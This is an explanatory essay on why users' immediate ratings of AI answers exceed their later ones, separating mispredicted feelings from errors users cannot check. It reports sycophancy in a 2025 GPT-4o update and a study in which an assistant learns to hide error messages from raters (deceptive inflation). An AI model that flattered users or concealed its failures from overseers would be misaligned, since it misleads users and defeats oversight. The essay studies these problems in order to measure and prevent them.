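# Why people rate AI help higher at first than later: mispredicted feelings or answers they could not check

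## Immediate ratings, later ratings and two reasons they differ

Companies that run AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI ask users to rate answers, usually with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply and sometimes with a score from 1 to 5. An *immediate rating* is a judgement the user gives during the conversation or just after it. A *later rating* is the same user's judgement of the same answer once time has passed, the user has acted on the advice, or new facts have emerged.

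People often rate an AI answer lower later than they did at first. In a two-week trial (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*), eight people rated answers twice, on average 44 hours apart, and most of the trust scores that changed went down. That sample is too small to show how common the drop is, but the drop is easy to measure with the *rating gap*, which is the immediate rating minus the later rating, averaged over many answers.

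It is harder to explain why users rate AI help higher at first than later. They may mispredict how they will feel about the consequences of an answer. Or they may know how they would feel but be unable to tell, when they rate the answer, that it is wrong. The explanation matters because companies use ratings to train assistants as well as to grade them.

### How ratings train an assistant

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, when a user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the company may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar arrangement for its business products, with storage for up to five years.

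*WildReward* (2026) infers a satisfaction score from 1 to 5 from the user's next message, so the user doesn't have to click a rating button. A reply like "That's helpful — can we apply it to drones?" counts as a 4. "Okay, next question" counts as a 3, unless the labeller judges the answer to be very good, which makes it a 4, or misleading, which makes it a 1. When the labeller judges the answer misleading, the score includes an opinion about correctness that the user never expressed.

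An assistant in training keeps writing new answers that nobody has rated, so developers usually put a second model in between. A *preference model* (many papers call it a reward model) is a model that developers train on human ratings to score answers, and whose scores they then use to train the assistant. Often the ratings are comparisons: a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. The preference model gives the answers scores s_A and s_B, and training adjusts the scores until they fit the raters' choices under this rule:

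P(rater picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

Equal scores mean even odds. A lead of one point means that a rater would pick A about 73% of the time.

Developers can also train an assistant on single reactions. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how Meta did this. Users of the Meta AI chatbot could hold a finger on a reply to give it a heart, and did so for about 0.1% of replies. The researchers assembled a million examples, each with some conversation history, a reply, and a 1 or a 0 for heart or no heart, and chose them so that a tenth had hearts. They trained a model on these examples to estimate the probability that a reply would get a heart. The assistant then produced four candidate replies to each prompt, and the researchers used the highest-scoring one to update the assistant, over roughly 10,000 steps.

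The method made hearts 28% more frequent in a live test of the most heavily optimised version. That version also wrote "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.7%, because people like to leave a heart at the end of a chat, so farewells had scored well. Users had also given hearts to factual answers they perceived as correct, and the resulting preference model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

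Meta combined the heart model with a safety model and a helpfulness model that learned from expert annotators' comparisons. Current training in general also draws on more than users' reactions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists considerations behind the reward, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them, but the company gave no weights. Anthropic also trains on a written statement of values, set out in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). It still uses human ratings too, and its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 mentions crowd workers who select between answers.

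So a bias in immediate ratings does not pass straight into an assistant, but it can still do damage. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that, among other changes, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update made the model markedly *sycophantic*, meaning that it tended to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism. OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company explained that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Small-scale tests before the launch had not revealed the problem because the users in them liked the new version, as might be expected if people generally respond well to flattery. Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* cites a 2026 study in *Science* whose participants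 found sycophantic answers more trustworthy and said they were more likely to come back for more.

### The usual case for later ratings

In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This instinct is common and has a respectable argument behind it.

An immediate rating is partly a forecast. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to a holiday itinerary is guessing how the holiday will go and how much they will enjoy it. A long line of psychological research suggests that people are bad at predicting how they will feel about an event. This error is called *affective misprediction*, and a person can make it even while picturing the event itself correctly. By the time of the later rating, the user has been on the holiday and doesn't need to guess, so the later rating should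 count for more where the two conflict.

Gebreegziabher and colleagues add that quick judgements rely on whatever is easiest to notice, such as fluent prose, while later ones can take account of outcomes and longer-term goals. Companies express similar ideas in the documents that guide their models. Askell and colleagues want Claude to encourage only the kinds of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection", and they warn against technology that serves people's short-term interest to their long-term detriment. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, announced guidance that models should understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions. thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* quotes an example from that guidance: "on reflection a user might regret sending an angry email".

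According to the same passage, the assistant may raise considerations the user has overlooked, but it should not treat its guess about what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. Giving priority to later ratings raises a similar problem, because a later rating is also a judgement from one particular moment. For example, a person who regrets an email in March may be glad of it by June.

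### The rival reading

When a user's rating of AI help falls, the user may have predicted their own feelings well and been wrong only about the facts. The usual argument overlooks this possibility because it assumes the user must have misjudged their feelings. This is a problem for the argument even before any question of paternalism arises.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, built a simulated shop that shows how this can happen. A customer needs a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot has the full table of product features. One chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of the televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. A customer who believes this will be pleased with the conversation but later disappointed with the television. The customer has not mispredicted their feelings, because they knew from the start that a television without 8K would disappoint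 them.

The mathematics in the paper has the same structure. It defines one value for the outcome the user forecasts at the end of the conversation and another for the outcome a separate model of the world predicts. Both values use the same user preferences and differ only in the beliefs about the state of the world, and the assistant's answer can distort the user's beliefs. Liang and colleagues propose *hindsight feedback*, meaning ratings that developers collect after the rater has seen real or simulated consequences of the answer. The theory behind it doesn't depend on people mispredicting their feelings, though hindsight feedback may also correct that error.

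The television buyer has no way to check the chatbot's answer. An answer has *unverifiable correctness* when a user cannot tell, with the knowledge, time and tools at hand, whether it is right. This depends on the person and the moment. An engineer with the data sheet open could have spotted the chatbot's error in seconds. It also differs from feeling unsure. In the trial by Gebreegziabher and colleagues, an estate agent who was "sure of the source" emailed ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy to her coworkers. One replied that the policy was no longer in force. The estate agent confirmed this elsewhere and described it as a case where her rating had changed.

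### Two users with the same ratings

Two invented cases make the contrast sharper.

A freelance designer asks an assistant whether she can deduct the cost of a suit bought for client meetings. The assistant says yes, which is wrong under the tax rules where she lives. But the answer is fluent and names a plausible category of expense, and she has neither the training nor the time to check it against the tax code. She gives it a 5 and claims the deduction. Eight months later, the tax office rejects the claim and adds a penalty, and she now gives the answer a 2.

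Her only mistake at the time of the first rating was to expect a smaller tax bill. She could have accurately described that day how she would feel about either a smaller bill or a penalty.

The other user is a man whose oldest friend has cancelled on him three times, most recently on the morning the man was moving house. He asks an assistant to help him write an angry message. Every fact in the draft is true. He expects his friend to take it badly and go quiet for a few weeks, and he expects to feel relieved to have said it. He gives the draft a 5 and sends it. The friend reacts as expected, but the man feels ashamed rather than relieved, and he now gives the same draft a 2.

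The friend reacts as the man expected, so this is a case of pure affective misprediction. If he had counted on an apology and got silence, he would also have been wrong about the friend. Many real regrets probably involve both mistakes.

| | Tax answer | Angry message |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 5 | 5 |
| Later rating | 2 | 2 |
| Drop | 3 | 3 |
| Facts in the answer | Wrong | Right |
| User's forecast of their own feelings | Right | Wrong |

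A thousand users produce a rating gap of 3 whether they are all like the designer, all like the man with the angry message, or any mixture of the two.

### What the gap hides from a developer

A *reveal*, which means telling the rater whether the answer was correct, would distinguish these two users immediately. If someone had told the designer on the first day that the suit was not deductible, her rating would have dropped sharply from 5. The man would still have given his message a 5 if he had learned that day that every fact in it was accurate.

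In ordinary use, people seldom learn that an answer was wrong, and when they do, they learn it late. The *discovery rate* is the share of wrong answers that the user knows are wrong by the time of the later rating. Suppose the tax office catches only one bad claim in ten. Nine designers in ten then still give the answer a 5, and the rating gap shrinks from 3 to 0.3, although every answer is as wrong as before. A small gap can therefore mean that the answers were good, or that they were bad and nobody has found out. Regret over an angry message doesn't depend on such a discovery, because there was no false statement to discover.

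The same difficulty affects measures that seem more long-term than a thumbs rating. Han and colleagues chose the heart partly because it correlated with retention. Users whose first-day share of hearts was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. But the designer could have happily used her assistant every day for the eight months before the tax office's letter arrived, and those visits would have counted in the answer's favour.

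Sycophancy makes the two sources even harder to tell apart because it can contribute to both. An assistant that tends to please will too readily agree that the suit is deductible and that the friend deserves a furious message. OpenAI's description of the GPT-4o update included "fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", which is close to the angry message, but a bias towards agreement can just as easily lead an assistant to endorse a false belief. The diagnosis "too much short-term feedback" covers both failures without identifying which one to repair.

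The two explanations call for very different fixes. A developer who thinks the gap comes from people mispredicting their feelings might have the assistant suggest a night's sleep before acting, but the designer would still claim the suit in the morning. A developer who blames bad information might have the assistant check every factual claim, but the man would still send the same message after the assistant confirmed the dates.

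## A formula that splits the rating gap

The designer and the man with the angry message both lowered their ratings from 5 to 2, but for different reasons. Simple algebra can separate their cases if we assume that an immediate rating is the user's forecast of the later one. This assumption fails for some ratings, but it is a reasonable place to start because both explanations of the gap rely on it.

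### The immediate rating as a forecast

Suppose a user thinks there is a 90% chance that an answer is right. She expects to rate it 4.5 a month from now if it turns out right and 2 if it turns out wrong. Her best guess at her later rating weights the two numbers by their chances:

0.9 × 4.5 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 4.25

No rating button accepts 4.25, but an average over many answers can land there. In general, the average immediate rating is

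R0 = p·f1 + (1 − p)·f0

The average later rating has the same form, with what actually happened in place of what the user expected:

R1 = q·s1 + (1 − q)·s0

This second equation assumes, for now, that users have discovered every wrong answer by the time they rate again.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance of being right that the user gives the answer at first | 0.9 |
| q | Share of answers that really are right | 0.6 |
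| f1 | Later rating the user predicts for a right answer | 4.5 |
| f0 | Later rating the user predicts for a wrong answer | 2.0 |
| s1 | Later rating a right answer actually gets | 4.2 |
| s0 | Later rating a wrong answer actually gets | 2.4 |

The rating gap is R0 − R1. To split it, imagine users who know how often the assistant is right but still predict their feelings as before. Their average rating would be q·f1 + (1 − q)·f0. This differs from R0 only in the belief about accuracy:

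R0 − [q·f1 + (1 − q)·f0] = (p − q)(f1 − f0)

And it differs from R1 only in the feelings:

[q·f1 + (1 − q)·f0] − R1 = q(f1 − s1) + (1 − q)(f0 − s0)

Adding the two lines cancels the imaginary users and leaves the whole gap:

R0 − R1 = (p − q)(f1 − f0) + q(f1 − s1) + (1 − q)(f0 − s0)

The first term is the *correctness part*. It is the user's overconfidence, p − q, times how much higher she expects to rate a right answer than a wrong one. The remaining terms make up the *feeling part*, which is the average error in her predictions of her later ratings.

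The designer was almost certain that she could deduct the suit, so her p was close to 1, while q was 0. Taking p as 1, her correctness part is (1 − 0)(5 − 2) = 3. Her feeling part is zero because she correctly predicted that she would rate a right answer 5 and a wrong one 2. The man's draft was accurate and he knew it, so p and q were both 1 and his correctness part is zero. His whole drop of 3 comes from f1 − s1.

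The feeling part, f1 − s1, covers every reason a user might rate an answer differently from how she predicted, once she knows whether it was right. For example, correct directions can lead to a road that closed that morning, or a user may rate more strictly because she has since tried a better assistant. Neither is affective misprediction, but both count toward the feeling part, so a large value doesn't by itself prove that people misjudge their emotions.

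Applying the formula to users' average values can also give the wrong average rating. Suppose one user has p = 1 and f1 = 5, and another has p = 0.8 and f1 = 4, both with f0 = 2. Their ratings are 5 and 3.6, which average 4.3. Putting their average p and average f1 into the formula gives 4.25, because the more trusting user also expects more from a right answer. The difference is small here, but a researcher can avoid it by splitting the gap for each user and then averaging the results.

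### The same gap, split two ways

With the example values, the average immediate rating is 4.25 and the average later rating is 0.6 × 4.2 + 0.4 × 2.4 = 3.48, so the gap is 0.77. The correctness part is (0.9 − 0.6)(4.5 − 2.0) = 0.75, and the feeling part is 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.02.

The users overestimated how pleased they would be with a right answer by 0.3 points and how much a wrong one would bother them by 0.4. The first error raises the forecast and the second lowers it, so they nearly cancel in the average, which makes the predictions look almost perfect. Ignoring the signs, the typical error was 0.34 points. A researcher who wants to know how well people predict their feelings therefore has to look at right and wrong answers separately.

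There is a second complication. The derivation corrected the users' beliefs first and their feelings second, but one could equally imagine users who predict their feelings perfectly and are still overconfident about the answers. Their average rating would be p·s1 + (1 − p)·s0 = 4.02. With this halfway point, the split becomes

R0 − R1 = (p − q)(s1 − s0) + p(f1 − s1) + (1 − p)(f0 − s0)

The correctness part is now 0.3 × 1.8 = 0.54 and the feeling part is 0.27 − 0.04 = 0.23. They still add up to 0.77, but the feeling part has grown from almost nothing to nearly a third of the total.

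This happens because the two errors multiply each other. The users were too confident by 0.3, and the effect of that overconfidence depends on how much it matters whether an answer is right. They expected this to make a difference of 2.5 points, but it made a difference of 1.8. The gap of 0.7 times the overconfidence of 0.3 is 0.21, the amount that moves from one column to the other. It belongs to both errors jointly. Labour economists have the same problem when they divide the wage gap between men and women into a share from differences in experience and schooling and a share from differences in how employers reward those things.

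Each order suits a different practical question, and neither is the true one. A developer can use the first to estimate how far immediate ratings would fall if users knew the assistant's real accuracy and nothing else changed. They would fall by 0.75, to 3.5. The second order applies if users learned only to predict their feelings better, in which case immediate ratings would fall by 0.23. A study that wants a single split could report 0.54 for correctness, 0.02 for feeling and 0.21 for the overlap.

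The two average ratings alone don't determine any of these numbers. An immediate average of 4.25 also fits users with p = 0.75, f1 = 5 and f0 = 2. If nothing else changes, the gap is still 0.77, but splitting it in the original order now gives 0.45 for the correctness part and 0.32 for the feeling part. Researchers have to measure beliefs and predicted ratings directly to choose between the two descriptions.

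### What happens when users miss the errors

So far the users have found every mistake. Now suppose that the discovery rate, d, is 25%, and that users rate an undiscovered wrong answer exactly as they would a right one. The average later rating becomes

R1 = q·s1 + (1 − q)[d·s0 + (1 − d)·s1]

which is 0.6 × 4.2 + 0.4 × (0.25 × 2.4 + 0.75 × 4.2) = 4.02. The gap shrinks from 0.77 to 0.23, although 40% of the answers are still wrong.

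A much better assistant, one that is right 90% of the time and whose users discover every error, has an average later rating of 0.9 × 4.2 + 0.1 × 2.4, which is also 4.02. If both sets of users start with the same expectations, the two assistants also have the same immediate rating and therefore the same gap. A developer couldn't tell from these averages whether an assistant is wrong 40% of the time or 10% of the time.

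Low discovery also distorts the split. Suppose a researcher measures p and the predicted ratings properly but relies on users to report which answers were right. If true accuracy is 60% and users discover only 25% of the wrong answers, they report that 90% were right, which happens to equal their original p. The correctness part is then zero, and the researcher attributes the whole gap to mispredicted feelings. The table gives the same calculation for other discovery rates, with the same true accuracy.

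| Discovery rate | Answers users later think were right | Later rating | Gap | Apparent correctness part | Apparent feeling part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 3.48 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 80% | 3.84 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 25% | 90% | 4.02 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 0% | 100% | 4.20 | 0.05 | −0.25 | 0.30 |

In the bottom row, users end up more confident than they began because none of the answers has been wrong that they know of. The fewer errors they discover, the more a problem with facts looks like a problem with mispredicted feelings. The split is therefore meaningful only if someone independent of the user checks the answers.

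No one knows the overall discovery rate for AI answers, but there is reason to think it is low in some areas. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) examines how Reddit users handle legal advice from AI. Only a minority verified the advice by comparing answers from several models, and some posted it to an online community for others to evaluate before acting. At the other extreme, people acted on it purely because it looked like a lawyer's work and was emotionally reassuring. Even users who compare models may miss errors that the models share.

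### Goods that buyers cannot judge even after use

Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1970s. Nelson (1970), in *Information and consumer behavior*, classified goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. A shopper can inspect clothes before paying for them, so clothes are a *search good*. A buyer has to drink a wine to learn whether it is good, so wine is an *experience good*. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added *credence goods*, which a buyer finds hard to judge even after using them. Car repairs are the usual example, because a customer whose car works again still doesn't know whether it needed the new part.

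The usual argument for later ratings rests on the assumption that an AI answer is an experience good, meaning that people can judge its quality after using it. This fits a recipe well. For the eight months before the tax office's letter arrived, though, the designer's tax advice was much closer to a credence good, whose quality is hard to judge even after use. It would have stayed that way if the tax office had never written.

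*The Economics of Consumer Information Acquisition* (1980) recommends applying Nelson's terms to attributes of a good instead of the whole good. This helps with AI answers because a single answer can have features of several kinds. Someone who asks for a train itinerary can see at once whether the reply is polite and clear. When she travels, she learns whether the connections work. She will probably never learn whether there was a cheaper ticket, so a later rating adds information about the connections but very little about the price.

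*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) describes two definitions of a credence good that economists use. Under the first, buyers can observe how much they benefited but not whether they received what they needed. Under the second, buyers know what they want but can't observe whether they got it or how much they benefited. Organic food fits the second definition, since a carrot grown with pesticide may taste the same as one grown without it.

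The first definition implies that users discover some types of error much more often than others. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, point out that a customer can typically judge afterwards whether a service was enough to solve the problem, but not whether it was necessary. If an assistant's fix for a broken laptop is too small, the laptop stays broken, so the user discovers the mistake and would later rate the help poorly. If the assistant recommends a new motherboard when the only problem is a loose cable, the laptop works again, so the user is grateful and would later rate the help well.

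Evidence from human experts suggests that this matters in practice. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Chiu and Karni describe a field experiment in which taxi drivers in Athens took passengers who knew less about the best routes on significantly longer detours. These passengers still reached their destinations, and many presumably thought the ride was fine.

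Experience with the seller doesn't necessarily help either. Dulleck and colleagues ran a laboratory market for credence goods with 936 participants. Letting consumers recognise a seller who had served them before made little difference to the market's efficiency, while making sellers liable for providing too little quality had a large effect. An earlier experiment by Steffen Huck and colleagues, which modelled experience goods, found that reputation did make trade more efficient. The two experiments differed in other ways too, but the contrast is what one would expect if feedback after a purchase improves sellers' behaviour mainly when buyers can judge what they got.

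The comparison is imperfect because a mechanic can profit from an unnecessary repair, whereas a chatbot doesn't bill for extra work. The assumption that an undiscovered error doesn't lower the later rating is also too strong for many credence goods. A user with a bad exercise plan may feel worse for months, and give a lower rating as a result, without ever suspecting the plan. If undiscovered wrong answers are rated 3.6 on average instead of 4.2, the later rating in the 25% example falls from 4.02 to 3.84 and the gap rises to 0.41.

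### What a partly informed rater teaches an assistant

The gap becomes more serious when developers train on the ratings, as they do in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which uses a preference model. Lang, Foote and colleagues worked out mathematically what happens when the raters see only part of what the assistant did (*When Your AIs Deceive You*, 2024).

In the paper's main example, an assistant has to install a graphics driver and CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics chips. The rater sees only a log of the commands' output. The assistant can add an instruction that discards a command's error messages. If the CUDA installation then fails, the log doesn't show the failure, and the rater has to guess whether the assistant hid it or never attempted the installation. A rater who thinks hiding is unlikely will prefer this log to one with a visible error. With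 enough such comparisons, the assistant learns to suppress the errors.

To make this general, Lang and colleagues assume that the rater chooses between two logs using the same rule as in the preference model's formula, except that the scores are now the values she believes lie behind each log. An assistant then has a true average value, J, and an apparent average value, J_obs, which is what its behaviour looks like to the rater. She may overestimate some episodes and underestimate others. The averages of these two errors satisfy

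average overestimate − average underestimate = J_obs − J

The right-hand side resembles the correctness part of the rating gap because both are the difference between how good the help seems and how good it is, with the user's values held fixed.

Their main theorem compares the best possible assistant with the one RLHF chooses, when the two differ. Suppose the best assistant is worth 10 but appears to be worth 8, while the chosen one is worth 7 but appears to be worth 9. Apparent value minus true value is −2 for the best assistant and +2 for the chosen one. By the equation above, that 4-point increase must come from more overestimation, less underestimation or both.

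Lang and colleagues call the first possibility *deceptive inflation*, in which the assistant looks better partly because the rater overestimates it more. The other is *overjustification*, in which the assistant reduces the rater's underestimation but does worse work as a result. They compare this to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how hard he worked and leaves no time to plan what comes next. A chatbot might do this by giving a page of supporting detail when the answer needed one line. They prove that an assistant chosen in this way must show at least one of the two, assuming that the same events always look the same to the rater and that the developer has unlimited comparisons.

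An overrated assistant isn't necessarily bad. In a small example with four actions, Lang and colleagues let a and b look identical to the rater, and likewise c and d. Suppose a is the most valuable action, followed by b, c and d, but attempts at a usually end in d. The best choice is then b, which the rater overrates because it looks like a. In another version, a is excellent and b is disastrous. Because the rater can't tell them apart, training avoids both and settles on c, which is better than it looks but worse than a. By changing the values, Lang and colleagues produced every combination of overrated or underrated with best or not best. So even when the rater's feelings are stable, the quality of an assistant can't be judged from the size of the gap.

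Lang and colleagues also show that J_obs equals J for a rater who knows exactly how the assistant tends to behave and reasons perfectly from what she sees, though they regard a rater with this much knowledge as unrealistic. She can be right on average without observing anything, just as a user who knows that an assistant is right 60% of the time can set p at 0.6 for every answer. The correctness part of her rating gap is therefore zero, even if she can't check any of the answers. But she still can't tell which answers are right, and if she gives them all a 3.5, a developer learns nothing about which ones to encourage.

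Correcting for the rater's beliefs can help in principle. When Lang and colleagues gave the training process the rater's exact beliefs, it found the best behaviour in three of four small test cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, although they attributed one of the three to luck. They also proved that even with this correction, the rater's choices don't always determine her values. If a successful installation produces the same log with and without suppressed errors, a developer can learn from her choices only the average value she places on the two outcomes, weighted by her beliefs. Any values with the same average fit her choices equally well, even after infinitely many comparisons. In some set-ups the remaining comparisons determine her values, but in others an assistant could satisfy all the feedback and still do what she would hate.

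A rater can have the same problem even when she can see everything. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give the example of an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture, where the rater may have every line in front of her but lack the skill to tell whether the proof is correct. Their model multiplies how strongly she believes each feature is present by how much she likes that feature. A developer who knew her beliefs could treat her feedback as evidence of what she thought she was rewarding. In an early experiment, people watching video of a simulated robot hand gave the hand credit for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. Their approval was still good evidence that they wanted the ball grasped, just as the designer's rating of 5 was good evidence that she wanted a valid deduction.

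Lang and Forré also mention that a person may not be able to express her values as an explicit number. This is closer to the question of mispredicted feelings, but they still treat those values as fixed in their model. So does the earlier paper, which assumes a "stateless" rater, one without changing internal states such as moods. Liang and colleagues also hold preferences fixed in their hindsight model. In the notation above, all three papers set f1 = s1 and f0 = s0. They prove that misinformed ratings can do damage by themselves, but they can't provide evidence that people predict their feelings well, because they assume it.

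### Ratings that forecast nothing

Everything so far assumes that the immediate rating is a forecast. There is some direct evidence that beliefs about the future affect people's judgements. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) considers raters who compare unfinished stretches of an agent's behaviour and so have to guess how the agent will carry on. In a human study, changing people's beliefs about the agent's abilities produced a statistically significant change in which behaviour they preferred, so their ratings must have depended partly on what they expected the agent to do next. The ratings may also have depended on other things, and someone judging an agent halfway through a task has more reason to look ahead than someone giving a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up.

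The hearts that Meta's users left on farewells are a good counterexample, since the users were enjoying a friendly moment and it is hard to believe they were predicting the long-term consequences of a goodbye. The same may be true of the people in Owens and colleagues' study who acted on emotional reassurance, if they felt better as soon as they read the reply.

Present pleasure could also affect the rating through the forecast. Compeau (1991), in *The Influence of Affect on Product Evaluations and Search Behavior*, argued that feelings give consumers information they use to make decisions. A user might take her comfort at a confident reply as a sign that it is reliable. Her pleasure then raises p, and the formula correctly counts the resulting error as overconfidence. The difficulty arises when pleasure affects the rating directly.

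Suppose an immediate rating is the average of a forecast and present pleasure. A user knows that the assistant is right 60% of the time, and she predicts her feelings as in the main example, so her forecast is 0.6 × 4.5 + 0.4 × 2.0 = 3.5. She also enjoys the conversation and would rate it 5 for that pleasure alone. Her immediate rating is therefore 4.25. Her later rating is 3.48 as before, so the gap is again 0.77.

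This user isn't overconfident, but a researcher who assumed p = 0.9 because it fits the rating would attribute 0.75 of that gap to overconfidence. The user accurately answered a different question from the one the researcher had in mind. Neither a fact-check nor a better prediction of her later feelings would lower the part of her rating that comes from enjoyment.

Researchers can test this assumption by asking users separately how likely an answer is to be right and how they would rate it later if it were right and if it were wrong. The formula uses these responses to predict the immediate rating, which researchers can compare with the rating the user actually gave. If the prediction is 3.5 and the user's actual ratings average 4.25, something other than a forecast accounts for the remaining 0.75.

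## Study designs that can tell the two sources apart

Revealing the facts on the first day would distinguish the designer's case from that of the man with the angry message. Waiting a month would also distinguish them, as long as neither person learns anything new about the facts, because only the man's rating would fall.

If a study shows only that ratings fall over time, either explanation could be true. A study supports the explanation that users could not check the answers if ratings fall when users learn that answers were wrong, before their feelings have had time to change. It supports the explanation that users mispredicted their feelings if they knew all along whether the answer was right and still rate it lower later than they had predicted.

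### Crossing a reveal with a delay

The most direct design varies both delay and feedback. Every participant gets an answer from an AI assistant and rates it. The researchers then randomly assign each participant to rate it again either within minutes or a month later. They also randomly assign whether the participant, before the second rating, learns if the answer was correct or reads an irrelevant note of the same length. The feedback has to cover right answers as well as wrong ones, because otherwise participants would take any message as a sign of an error.

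Suppose that everyone gives a first rating of 5, and that one designer in ten discovers the tax error on her own within the month. The average second ratings would be:

| Second rating | Designers | Men with the angry message |
|---|---|---|
| Within minutes, no reveal | 5 | 5 |
| Within minutes, after a reveal | 2 | 5 |
| A month later, no reveal | 4.7 | 2 |
| A month later, after a reveal | 2 | 2 |

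The two middle rows separate the explanations. A researcher who collected only the bottom row would see the same drop in both groups.

Real users' ratings will reflect both sources. With the values from the worked example (users think 90% of answers are right, 60% really are, and users discover a quarter of the errors on their own), the four averages are 4.25, 3.50, 4.02 and 3.48, in the order of the table. Telling users immediately whether the answer was right lowers the average rating by 0.75, which is the correctness part, (p − q)(f1 − f0). These users still have to guess how they will feel about the answer in a month. After that month, their average falls from 3.50 to 3.48, and this drop of 0.02 is the feeling part.

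After a month, the reveal lowers ratings by only 0.54, from 4.02 to 3.48. The difference between 0.75 and 0.54 is an *interaction* of 0.21, meaning that the effect of the reveal depends on when it comes. The interaction is hard to interpret by itself because some users have already found their errors, and so learn nothing new from the reveal, while users also care less about errors than they expected to. If users had found every error, a late reveal would have no effect and the interaction would be 0.75.

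The design assumes that a reveal changes only what users believe about the answer, but someone who has just learned that an assistant misled her may also rate the answer lower out of irritation. If irritation lowers ratings by 0.2 points within minutes and is gone a month later, the researcher will calculate a correctness part of 0.95 and a feeling part of −0.18. One precaution is to ask participants right after the reveal both how they rate the answer now and how they expect to rate it in a month.

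### How many people such a study needs

Ratings vary a lot from person to person, so small studies can easily miss real differences. The usual formula for comparing two groups is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where n is the number of people in each group, σ is the standard deviation of the ratings and δ is the difference the researcher wants to detect. The number 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With a standard deviation of 1.1 on a five-point scale, detecting a difference of 0.3 takes about 211 people per group.

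Detecting an interaction of 0.3 requires about 422 people in each of the four cells, or nearly 1,700 in total. An interaction is a difference between two differences, so its estimate contains the random error of four averages instead of two.

In the worked example, the sample size needed depends heavily on which effect the study is meant to detect. About 34 people per group would be enough to detect the correctness part of 0.75, but the interaction of 0.21 would take about 860 per cell. The feeling part of 0.02 would take more than 47,000 per group, which is impractical. It is this small because it averages an error of 0.3 in one direction and 0.4 in the other, which nearly cancel. If a researcher analysed right and wrong answers separately, and 60% of answers were right, about 350 people per group would be enough to detect both errors.

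Researchers also need fewer participants if they adjust for the first rating. If first and second ratings have a correlation of 0.6, the required sample falls from 211 people to about 135. Collecting many ratings from a few people helps less, because one person's ratings tend to resemble each other.

### Asking users for their forecasts

In a second design, researchers ask the user directly for the quantities in the formula. Right after her first rating, she states how likely the answer is to be right, and how she would rate it in a month if it turned out to be right and if it turned out to be wrong. Independent experts check the answer. A month later, she learns their verdict and rates the answer again.

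This design gives more detail about a single person than any other. Suppose a user thinks an answer has a 90% chance of being correct, and expects to rate it 4.5 if it is correct and 2 if it is wrong. Her forecast is therefore 4.25. The answer turns out to be wrong and she later rates it 2.4, which is 1.85 below her forecast. Her misjudgment of whether the answer was correct accounts for a drop of 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25. Her misprediction of how she would feel contributes 2 − 2.4 = −0.4, because she minded the error less than she had expected.

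Researchers can't calculate the alternative split for a single person, because it depends on how much that person's later rating would differ between a right answer and a wrong one, and each person receives only one. They can estimate the average difference by randomly assigning users right or wrong answers.

The main worry is that the questions change the ratings. Users who have to state the chance of an error may start to doubt an answer they would otherwise have trusted, so the questions should come after the first rating. Stating a forecast can also influence the later rating. Lecture slides by Bushong (2025), *Projection Bias*, describe an experiment by Loewenstein and Adler in which some students predicted the price at which they would sell a mug if they owned it. They predicted $3.73 on average but asked for $5.40 once they had the mug, while students who had made no prediction asked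 for $6.46. The predictions were too low, and making them may also have lowered the later asking prices. With only 27 students, the gap between the two groups' asking prices could be chance, although 39 students at another university showed a smaller gap in the same direction. Including a group that rates the answer later without having made a forecast would show whether this happens with AI help.

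### Comparing tasks that users can and cannot check

A cheaper approach is to compare rating gaps across kinds of task. A user can fully check a spreadsheet formula by testing it on numbers she knows, but she can't easily check an answer about tax law, and a birthday poem has no right answer.

When users check an answer before rating it, they know whether it is right, so the correctness part is zero and any gap comes from the feeling part. The correctness part is also zero for the poem, so the formula reduces to the predicted rating minus the actual one. The gap for a tax answer can have both parts. Affective misprediction alone would produce gaps in all three kinds of task, while unverifiable correctness alone would produce them only for the tax answers, and only after users discovered the errors.

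Subtracting the drop in ratings for checkable tasks from the drop for uncheckable ones gives the effect of errors users missed at first only if users mispredict their feelings equally for both. This is a strong assumption, because people probably have steadier feelings about a spreadsheet formula than about a medical decision.

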